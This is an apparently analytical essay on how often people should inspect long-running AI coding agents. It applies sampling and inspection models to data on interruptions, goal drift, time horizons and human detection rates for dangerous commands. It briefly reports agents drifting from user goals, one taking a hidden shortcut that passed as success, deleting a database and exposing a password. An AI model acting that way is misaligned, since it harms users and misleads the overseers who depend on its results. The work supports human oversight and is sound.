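Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push newcomers toward approving each action. The experienced group may also overrepresent people who like working this way, since those who don't are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

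A turn can also contain more work for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, but about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If newcomers resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, newcomers interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. Interruptions per action would then fall with experience, even though interruptions per turn rise. This calculation is rough, because someone who has run hundreds of sessions can still be a novice at a particular task.

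Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had a model sort half a million of them by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
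| To change the requirements | 5% |

A person can notice that an agent is slow without reading its work. In Wickens's terms, a long wait is salient, unlike a wrong assumption made at step 300.

An agent can prompt a person to look by stopping to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval for an action. Because these stops depend on the agent flagging a doubt, they don't help a person catch mistakes it hasn't flagged.

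OpenAI reports on its own researchers, who give agents longer tasks. Over the six months before September 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Because those hours are human time, the figure doesn't show how often people intervened per hour of the agent's work. It also counts a task with one correction the same as a task with 20. And because it covers only successful tasks, it can't show whether intervening helped without a matching figure for failed ones.

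Interventions can also become rarer as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the rise among experienced customers, because the staff figure counts interventions per session, the customer figure counts interrupted turns, and the two groups differ.

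### Looks that leave no record

These figures don't measure how often people look. Nine interruptions in 100 turns could come from nine looks that each led to an interruption, or from 90 looks of which one in ten did. A rise from five to nine could likewise mean that people looked 80% more often and reacted as before, or that they looked half as often but were 3.6 times as likely to interrupt when they did, perhaps because they waited for obvious trouble. Anthropic takes the rise as a sign of active monitoring, but the data fit both explanations. Some interruptions also happen without a look, such as when a user changes their mind about what they want.

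The problem is worst for long runs. The eight-hour example is a single turn if the agent never stops. A person who inspects the work every hour and finds it satisfactory leaves the same record, zero interruptions, as a person who goes out for the day. Auto-approval is just as ambiguous, since someone may turn it on and still read every line as it appears. A manual approval doesn't prove that the person read the command, either. Records of when a user opened and scrolled through the trajectory would be a better measure of how often they looked, though they still wouldn't show what the person noticed or understood.

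Field observation can show why people looked. In a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a team testing agents on ordinary research tasks in a computational biology laboratory. The team ran the agents under conditions fixed in advance and examined the outputs, logs and trajectories afterward, rather than watching continuously. These inspections were routine, so they didn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

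This mattered in a task about fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within the allowed error and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result, which they had reason to do because their job was to evaluate agents. A biologist who only wanted the average speeds would have seen a tidy file of plausible numbers and probably moved on.

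The laboratory's lead researcher also had a quicker check for a different task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs as two colored lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Large errors are easy to see in the plot, and checking it takes only a few seconds.

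A plot prompts people to look further only when an error visibly changes it. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list as zero, while MATLAB numbers it as one. If an agent passes data between the two without correcting for this, every label can move by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the two lines in the plot still alternate, so someone who uses the plot to decide whether to look further will see no reason to.

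## The cost of a look against growing uncertainty

A five-minute look should save at least five minutes of somebody's time. The rules for dials leave out this comparison because a glance at a dial takes almost no time. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) looked for the time between samples that gives a supervisor the highest payoff. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available.

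On this view, the value of a look is how much it improves the person's next decision. A second look straight after the first adds almost nothing, because the person already knows the state of the work. As time passes, the work may differ more from what the person last saw, so a new look is more likely to change what they tell the agent to do.

### Valuing a look in advance

Sheridan used preposterior analysis, a method that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed. Statisticians call a person's beliefs after seeing evidence "posterior", and a person does preposterior analysis before seeing the evidence. They list what a look might show, work out what they would do in each case, and average the results. The value of the look is that average minus the best they could do without looking.

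Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent has strayed from the design they want. Letting it continue means 60 minutes of rework if it has strayed and none if it hasn't. Ordering it back to the design takes 20 minutes either way. Without a look, letting it continue is slightly better, because it leads to 18 minutes of rework on average. With a look, the person gives the order only if the agent has strayed, which takes 6 minutes on average (30% of 20). The look therefore saves an average of 12 minutes and takes five.

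The look would be worth only two minutes at a 5% chance of wandering, because the person would almost certainly find nothing and let the agent continue anyway. It would also be worth two minutes at 90%, because they would almost certainly give the order anyway. With these numbers, a look is worthwhile only when the chance is between 12.5% and 75%. Someone who is nearly sure that the agent has gone wrong should correct it without checking first.

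In symbols, let θ be the true state of the work, u the person's instruction, ℓ(u, θ) the resulting loss and x what the look shows. E stands for an average over the possibilities. The value of a look is

V = min_u E[ℓ(u, θ)] − E_x( min_u E[ℓ(u, θ) | x] )

The first term is the expected loss from the best instruction the person can give without looking. The second is the expected loss when they look first and fit the instruction to what they see. V can't be negative, since the person can always ignore x, but looking is worthwhile only if V is greater than c.

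### When uncertainty keeps growing

To turn this into a schedule, we need to know how quickly the information from a look becomes outdated. Suppose the agent in the eight-hour example makes no serious mistakes, but the program gradually becomes simpler or more elaborate than the user wants. Each small choice shifts it slightly in one of those directions. If the shifts are independent, the variance of the supervisor's estimate, which is its average squared error, grows by a constant amount, a, every hour. The typical error grows more slowly and is twice as large after four hours as after one.

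Suppose also that each unit of squared error adds a penalty of k per hour. Squaring keeps the penalty near zero for small errors and makes it grow quickly for larger ones, so an error of two units adds four times the penalty of an error of one.

If a look reveals the exact state and the person corrects it at once, the variance returns to zero. After t hours it is at, and the loss is building up at a rate of kat. Over a whole interval T, that adds up to kaT²/2. Adding the cost of one look and dividing by T gives

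cost per hour = c/T + kaT/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + ka/2, is zero:

best T = √(2c/(ka))

Suppose the variance grows by one unit an hour and each unit causes 10 minutes of rework an hour. If each look takes five minutes, the best interval between looks is √(2 × 5/10), or one hour. Over the eight-hour run, the looks take 40 minutes and the drift causes another 40 minutes of rework. These two amounts of time are always equal at the best interval. If the person doesn't look until the end, the drift causes 320 minutes of rework.

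The person doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. Looking every half hour or every two hours would raise the total from 80 minutes to 100, and choosing half or double the best interval always raises the total by the same 25%.

Because of the square root, an agent that speeds up enough to double a needs only about 1.4 times as many looks. The sampling theorem would require twice as many for a process that changes twice as fast. The increase is smaller here because tolerating a little more error is better than adding enough looks to keep the error where it was.

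### When uncertainty levels off

An agent may not wander without limit. It might reread the specification from time to time, or fail a test whenever it strays too far. Its errors then tend to shrink without anyone's help, and the variance t hours after a look is

A(1 − e^(−bt))

The variance approaches A at a rate set by b. At first it grows by Ab an hour, which corresponds to a in the simpler model.

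If nobody looks, the cost settles at kA per hour. A look resets the cost to zero, and it then climbs back toward that level. At time t after the look, the cost is kAe^(−bt) per hour lower than if the person had never looked. Over all future time, this saving adds up to kA/b. No look can save more than that, so if c is at least kA/b, looking is never worthwhile, however long the person waits.

When c is lower, the best interval satisfies

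(1 + bT)e^(−bT) = 1 − cb/(kA)

The following table again assumes a five-minute look and a loss of 10 minutes per unit. In every row, the variance initially grows by one unit an hour.

| Level the variance approaches (A) | Growth constant (b, per hour) | Most one look can save (minutes) | Best interval | Cost per hour at that interval (minutes) | Eventual cost per hour without looks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
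| No limit | | No limit | 60 minutes | 10.0 | Keeps rising |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40 | 73 minutes | 9.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 101 minutes | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Never look | 5.0 | 5 |

These four agents would be hard to tell apart in the first few minutes after a look, yet the right wait before the next look ranges from an hour to forever. A person who measures only how fast an agent starts to drift can't tell which row describes their agent.

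The user still loses five minutes an hour to the agent in the last row, but its departures mostly disappear within about half an hour, so a look takes more time than it saves by removing them slightly sooner. The formula also fits an agent that falls back into a bad habit soon after each correction. In that case the person should change something that lasts, such as the standing instructions or a test, since reducing A saves time in every later hour.

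### Do agents drift without limit?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' drift from the user's goal leveled off. It measured how far the word-by-word predictions of three open-weight models differed from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to the goal. In one task, a model rewrote a passage eight times as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while new instructions pushed it to be conversational and add personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The gap fluctuated around a steady level in both tasks.

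Reminding the simulated customers of the goal reduced the average gap by 6% to 12% and raised an AI judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their roles from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The evidence was mixed in the rewriting task, where reminders lowered the estimated steady level for the smaller LLaMA model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7.

Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls the models back toward the steady level, because a large gap at one turn tended to be followed by a decrease. When they fitted a line relating the change in the gap to its current size, the slope for the larger LLaMA model without reminders was about −1.05. But the slope would also be about −1 if the gap varied randomly around a fixed level, with each turn unrelated to the last. The model may therefore have differed from GPT-4.1 by a roughly constant amount from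 the start, with no gradual drift to pull back. Eight turns also provide only seven changes for fitting the line, too few to rule out slow growth.

Longer tests give more reason to worry. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents drift from their assigned goal over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when something in the environment pressed them to abandon the goal, though some held to it much better than others. It also found signs that agents became more prone to copy patterns in their context as the context grew. If so, *a* could increase during a run, and the intervals between looks should get shorter.

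Newer agents drift less from their goals, but how well they resist drift depends on what is already in their context. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits, and they kept to that goal well under pressure. But when they started from a record in which a weaker agent had drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. An agent that normally recovers from small departures from its goal may therefore stop recovering once its trajectory contains enough of them, or when it takes over a job from a cheaper model.

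A person can get some evidence of whether there is a limit to how far the work departs from what they want by scoring the departure at each look and squaring the scores. If there is no limit, the average squared departure should be about four times as large after four hours as after one. For the agent in the third row of the table, it would be only about 1.6 times as large. Someone who always looks every hour can't make this comparison, so a few longer gaps are useful on work where mistakes do little harm.

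### People avoid long intervals

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people choose good sampling intervals when each sample has a cost. Participants had to predict a randomly wandering signal, choosing when to read it and what value to set a control to between readings. Their score combined the average sampling cost with the average squared difference between the signal and the control, much like the cost formula above. The signal was white noise passed through a second-order filter, which smooths out sudden jumps and makes the near future partly predictable.

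People departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For instance, they tended to avoid long intervals even when the best strategy called for one. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's choices closest to optimal, and measured how far the person was from the best strategy by comparing that signal with the real one. Someone who samples too often, for example, may be acting as if the signal were less predictable than it is.

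Senders's students made a similar error by looking at the slowest dials far more often than either sampling rule required. This error usually wastes little time. Someone who looks every hour when every two hours would be best loses only 25% more time. The error wastes more when it would be best not to look at all. In the last row of the table, looking every hour would raise the time lost from 5 minutes an hour to nearly 8.

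This experiment doesn't show that people look at their agents too often. Participants had no task other than predicting the signal, and they had a reason to think constantly about sampling. A person with a meeting to attend may forget the agent altogether.

### If the costs are uncertain

Few users could say how much a unit of squared error matters to them, but the square root in the rule reduces the effect of a bad estimate. If a person's estimate of k is four times too high, they will look twice as often as they should and incur the same 25% penalty.

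The time a look takes is also rarely fixed, because a longer interval leaves more to read. Suppose a look takes two minutes for the interruption plus three minutes for each hour of new work. Reading then takes three minutes per hour of the run at any interval, so it doesn't affect which interval is best. Only the two-minute interruption counts as c in the formula, which shortens the best interval from an hour to about 38 minutes. People who use the full length of a typical look as c will therefore wait too long, unless they read only a fixed amount each time.

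### When corrections are late or fail

Sheridan's supervisor resets the controls with each sample, but an agent might take half an hour to finish a test run before it acts on a new message, and by then it has drifted further. If drift has no limit, this delay adds five minutes to the time lost in each hour in the example, but it doesn't change the best interval, because looking more often can't recover that time.

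If drift levels off, a delay in correcting the agent can make looking pointless. For the agent in the third row, a correction that took effect an hour late would save at most 3.7 minutes, which is less time than the look takes.

The agent may also misunderstand the correction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents on requests that users edited partway through. The edits hurt performance, mostly for reasons other than the longer conversation. In tasks that required calling software functions, agents often put a replacement value in the wrong place, as if a user had changed a delivery date and the agent had changed the billing date. If corrections work only half the time and the person doesn't find out until the next look, the best interval in the hourly example falls to about 35 minutes and the time lost per hour rises from 10 minutes to about 17.

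The results on inherited drift suggest that corrections can also fail because the earlier bad work remains in the record the agent reads. Restarting from the last good version with a fresh record may work better than adding another instruction, though it takes longer.

Even a successful look may give only a rough idea of the state of the work. *Variable sampling interval control strategies for a process control problem* (1995) models a factory-style process that drifts as a random walk, with random error in each measurement. A Kalman filter estimates the true state by weighing each new measurement against a forecast from the earlier ones. The strategy then sets limits for when to adjust the process and when to measure it again. In the simple model, the person removes the whole error at each look, so the next interval is the same whatever they found. If they leave small errors alone, the next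 interval should depend on what they found, as in Senders's conditional model.

### Drift and sudden failure

The model assumes that uncertainty builds up through many small changes. Sudden errors can break that assumption even if they raise the variance by the same amount on average. An agent that strays slightly from what the user wants every hour could have the same *a* as one that works perfectly for weeks and then does something disastrous.

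The formula would assign both agents the same interval, but a person who had to estimate *a* from their own looks would choose very different intervals for them. In the example of the deleted customer database, hourly looks before the deletion would have found no departures, so the person would have estimated *a* as zero and the best interval as infinite.

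## The chance that something has gone wrong since the last look

A sudden error can happen at any time after a look, without gradual warning. Maintenance engineers have the same problem with standby equipment, such as a backup generator that can break in storage without anyone knowing until they test it. *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* describes inspection models as covering systems whose failures are "detected by inspections only".

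These models depend on the hazard rate, λ, and inspections that find no serious error give only a rough upper limit for it. At a rate of 0.37 an hour, one in 20 eight-hour runs would still contain no serious error. Someone who has seen an agent work for eight hours without a serious error can therefore rule out rates much above 0.37, but not the 0.2 in the example.

### The best interval for a constant hazard

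In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out how often to inspect equipment that fails in this way. They minimized the total cost until the failure is discovered, counting c for each look and L for each hour between the failure and the look that reveals it. The simplest version assumes that a look never misses an error.

If no error has happened yet, the chance of one in the next interval is 1 − e^(−λT). On average, the person therefore makes 1/(1 − e^(−λT)) looks and finds the error after T/(1 − e^(−λT)) hours. The error itself happens after 1/λ hours on average, and the difference between these two times is the average detection delay. The expected cost is therefore

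(c + LT)/(1 − e^(−λT)) − L/λ

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best interval:

e^(λT) − λT − 1 = λc/L

In the eight-hour example, the right side is 0.2 × 5/60, or about 0.017. The equation then holds when λT is 0.177, so the best interval is 53 minutes.

If λT is small, the left side is close to (λT)²/2, which gives a simpler rule:

T ≈ √(2c/(λL))

This gives 55 minutes. The formula is the square-root rule for drift with λL in place of ka. The chance of an error during an interval is about λT, and an error goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the expected loss per interval is about λLT²/2. Like the loss from drift, this loss grows with the square of the interval.

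The 1963 formula only counts losses until the person finds the error, but a corrected agent carries on working. For a run with corrections, looking every 58 minutes minimizes the time lost per hour. The difference hardly matters, since nine looks 53 minutes apart and eight looks an hour apart both lose about 85 minutes to looks and rework over the run. Looking every ten minutes, or only at the end, loses about four hours.

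Quadrupling the hazard to 0.8 an hour roughly halves the best interval, to 26 minutes, and cutting the hazard by three quarters, to 0.05 an hour, roughly doubles the interval, to 108 minutes. A rough estimate of the hazard is therefore good enough, as with drift.

### When the hazard changes during a run

The hazard may be high while an agent is designing a database and low while it is writing documentation. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, handled changing hazards by treating looks as a continuous rate, n(t) looks an hour. Around time t, looks cost c·n(t) an hour. An error waits 1/(2n(t)) hours on average before someone finds it, so the expected loss is λ(t)L/(2n(t)) an hour. The sum of the two is lowest when the interval, 1/n(t), is

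√(2c/(λ(t)L))

Looks should therefore be spaced in proportion to 1/√λ(t). The approximation works if the hazard changes little between one look and the next.

The following table applies this to three versions of the eight-hour run, all with an average hazard of 0.2 an hour.

| Hazard during the run | Best spacing | Time lost to looks and rework |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Every 55 minutes | 88 minutes |
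| Rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 an hour | First look after 1 hour 57 minutes, with gaps shrinking to about 40 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 0.7 an hour for two hours, then 0.033 | Every 29 minutes, then every 2 hours 14 minutes | 68 minutes |

The first total is 88 minutes rather than 85 because it comes from the approximate formula. Looking every 55 minutes would give a total of 88 minutes in all three cases. Adjusting the schedule to the hazard saves only five minutes when the hazard rises steadily, but 20 when most of the risk is in the first two hours.

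Keller also gave a solution for an unknown probability of failure, which minimizes the worst-case loss. For a single error in the eight-hour run, each gap has to be shorter than the last by c/L, or five minutes, because the person has already made more looks by the time a later error happens. The first look comes after 67 minutes, the next 62 minutes later, and so on for 14 looks. A single error can then lose at most 72 minutes, including the looks. But a run with no errors still takes 70 minutes of looks, compared with 45 under the 53-minute schedule.

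### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how agents fail on long tasks come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

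Recent horizon estimates are long but imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set had too few long tasks, and METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set that includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

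### The half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to turn a horizon into a hazard rate. He noticed that the data then available fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, H, is the agent's half-life:

λ = ln 2 / H

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task.

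Under the proposal's constant hazard, an agent's horizon for 80% success should be about a third of its horizon for 50% success, and its horizon for 99% success about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, which means agents failed short tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict.

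### From human time to clock time

Ord's λ is the chance of failure per hour of human work, but a person schedules inspections by the clock. According to METR, agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 human hours and works five times as fast as a person. Its λ is ln 2/40, or 0.017 per human hour, which is 0.087 per clock hour. It does 40 human hours of work in eight clock hours, with a 50% chance of no failure in that time. With the costs in the example, the best interval between inspections is 83 minutes.

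The table repeats the calculation for the estimates of Claude Opus 4.6, assuming the same speed.

| 50% horizon (human hours) | Hazard per clock hour | Chance of no failure in eight hours | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (low estimate for Opus 4.6) | 0.65 | 0.5% | 30 minutes |
| 12 (central estimate for Opus 4.6) | 0.29 | 10% | 46 minutes |
| 40 (one working week) | 0.087 | 50% | 83 minutes |
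| 66 (high estimate for Opus 4.6) | 0.053 | 66% | 107 minutes |

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is so wide that the chance of a clean run is almost unknown, but across that range the best time between inspections varies only from half an hour to under two hours. Other errors in the horizon also have a reduced effect on the best time between inspections. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the best time between inspections by a factor of about 1.5.

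The speed is another weak point, because a single figure can't describe all kinds of work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) separates the human time for a task from the number of steps an agent needs, since a pilot study found that the two can diverge significantly between domains. Speed may also affect the loss rate. If a person had to redo the lost work by hand, each hour the agent wasted would count as five hours lost rather than one, and the best interval for the 40-hour horizon would fall from 83 minutes to 37.

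### Is the hazard constant?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and every model's estimate was significantly below 1. The estimate for humans was about 0.37.

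Results from OpenAI's research work look similar. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the hazard were constant, they would have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%.

However, success can decline slowly with length even if no task's hazard ever falls. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1 per hour. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55. After three hours, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average hazard is 0.16. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

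Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curves of success against task length can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a falling hazard. The curves are even compatible with a hazard that rises within every task. But METR runs each agent on the same task several times, and Zhao used these repeated runs to tell the explanations apart.

The test compares the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with the chance that a single run of a longer, equally difficult task succeeds. If the hazard is constant, the two chances should be equal when the longer task takes two hours, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the chances match at less than two hours. If the hazard falls, they match at more than two hours.

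Zhao found no model for which the matching length was reliably more than double, and so no evidence of a falling hazard. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, it was reliably less than double, with a median of about 1.3 times, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer data, it was reliably less than double for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks for which METR had measured human times, it was not reliably less than double for any of the ten strong models, which left no evidence of a rising hazard.

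Even the positive results have another explanation, which Zhao acknowledges. Longer tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests, without the risk rising during any one task. METR's data include each task at only one length, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

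*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the hazard accelerates, and reports that agents can collapse in as few as 16 self-directed steps. This and the earlier evidence that agents drift more as their context grows make a rising hazard plausible. But many agents in 2026 work for hundreds of steps, so a collapse after 16 probably reflects the models and tasks tested more than agents in general.

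Some researchers doubt that failures build up minute by minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess. On that view, a long task is hard because it demands more skill, not because it contains more chances to slip. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, which also conflicts with a constant risk per minute of human time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that success depends more on the task than on luck. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

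The choice of hazard model greatly affects the expected risk early in a run but has less effect on the best spacing between looks. For the agent with the 40-hour horizon, the chance of failure in the first hour on the clock is about 18% if k is 0.6, 8% if the hazard is constant and 1% if k is 2. If k is 0.6, the gap between looks should grow by only about half between the first hour and the eighth. If k is 2, the hazard rises steadily from zero, as in the second row of the earlier table, where adjusting the schedule saved five minutes.

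A person who can't tell in advance whether a task is easy or hard also has good reason to relax as the run goes on, because after several looks that find nothing wrong, the task is more likely to be an easy one. Someone who already knows that the task is hard has less reason to relax.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score the results. Real work often has none of these advantages. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and Kwa and colleagues saw them struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

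An agent's horizon could be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate for OpenAI's own research work, so the real-work figure is about 12 minutes. If both figures were right and all else were equal, a person supervising real work would need to look more than 11 times as often as the benchmark suggests. But the 26.7 hours comes from a general index of AI capability, not a direct measurement of the horizon.

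In OpenAI's data, a task also counts as a success only if nobody intervened, and people intervene for many reasons besides serious errors. The 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight human hours implies a horizon of about four hours. For an agent working five times as fast as a person, the hazard would be about 0.87 per hour and the best interval 26 minutes. But if only one intervention in ten dealt with a serious error, the hazard would be 0.087 per hour and the best interval 83 minutes, the same as for the agent with the 40-hour horizon.

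The hazard also depends on the type of work. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If the tasks were equally long, the hazard would be almost six times as high for the coding, and a person should check it about 2.4 times as often.

### Failures that matter to a supervisor

A failed task isn't necessarily a serious error. An agent that gives up and reports that it couldn't finish has failed METR's test, but it has done little harm and hidden nothing. Checking every hour wouldn't help much, since the person can read what happened in the agent's report. A hazard rate based on horizons counts these failures, so in this respect it is too high. But it is too low where an agent produces a correct result and does damage on the way, such as exposing a password in a public file. METR checks successful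 runs for cheating, but a benchmark score doesn't measure every kind of harm an agent could do.

Horizons also leave out errors that the agent repairs before it finishes, because METR scores the final result. Ord originally took the good fit of a constant hazard as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions.

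A person can look less often when errors come to light on their own. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system that shows symptoms some time after it fails, so a person can discover the failure by looking or by waiting. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose tests eventually expose its mistakes. Suppose errors in the eight-hour example come to light after an hour on average, with a constant chance of discovery at each moment, and the agent then fixes them. The best interval rises from about 55 minutes to 85. If errors come to light within about 39 minutes on average, looking takes more time than it saves. These figures don't apply to mistakes that the tests can't expose, such as a misunderstood requirement that the agent has also written into the tests.

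A person who uses an agent regularly can estimate the hazard from their own records, counting only the errors that matter to them. If they found three serious errors in 40 hours of similar work, the estimate is 0.075 an hour, and the best interval between looks is about an hour and a half. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard runs from about 0.015 to 0.22 an hour, so the best time between looks could be anywhere from 52 minutes to more than three hours. The estimate will be too low if the person missed some errors, and it may no longer apply after a change of model.

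## What a look catches

The intervals calculated so far assume that a look reveals every serious error. In experiments, people who checked an agent's work often missed more than half of the errors, so a realistic schedule has to account for the detection probability, d.

### Intervals for imperfect looks

Suppose each look has the same chance, d, of revealing an error, regardless of what happened at earlier looks. As before, an error waits T/2 on average for the first look. Finding it takes 1/d looks on average, and each look after the first adds another T. The mean detection delay is therefore

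T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If errors arrive at a rate of λ an hour, the expected cost per hour is

c/T + λLT(1/d − 1/2)

This is lowest when

T ≈ √(c/(λL(1/d − 1/2)))

If d is 1, this is the same square-root rule as before. The table applies it to the eight-hour example.

| Detection probability (d) | Best interval | Average delay | Time lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 minutes |
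| 0.5 | 32 minutes | 47 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 0.136 | 15 minutes | 101 minutes | 41 minutes |

The last row can't be right, because losing 41 minutes an hour would add up to almost five and a half hours over the run, and someone who never looks loses only four hours. The formula assumes that the run never ends and that new errors keep adding to the loss while an old one goes unnoticed. In the example, the run stops after eight hours, and a second error adds nothing to the loss until someone has fixed the first. These differences hardly matter when delays are short, but they do when the average delay is 101 minutes.

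When d is 0.136, calculating the loss look by look over the eight-hour run gives a best interval of about 45 minutes, with a total loss of about 3 hours 40 minutes. Looking every 15 minutes loses about 4 hours 20 minutes, which is more than never looking. When d is 0.5, the formula's interval loses only three or four minutes more over the day than the true best interval.

No schedule helps much if a person catches only 13.6% of errors per look. Catching half of them would help far more, reducing the loss to just over two hours if the person looked about every 45 minutes.

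### Anthropic's test of manual approval

The figure of 13.6% comes from a study that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.)

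The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated monitor, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who approve commands without reading them get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of those who reached 50.

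In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, which isn't alarming in itself because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, and it doesn't come up dozens of times a day. The 39% isn't a detection rate, because a user may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

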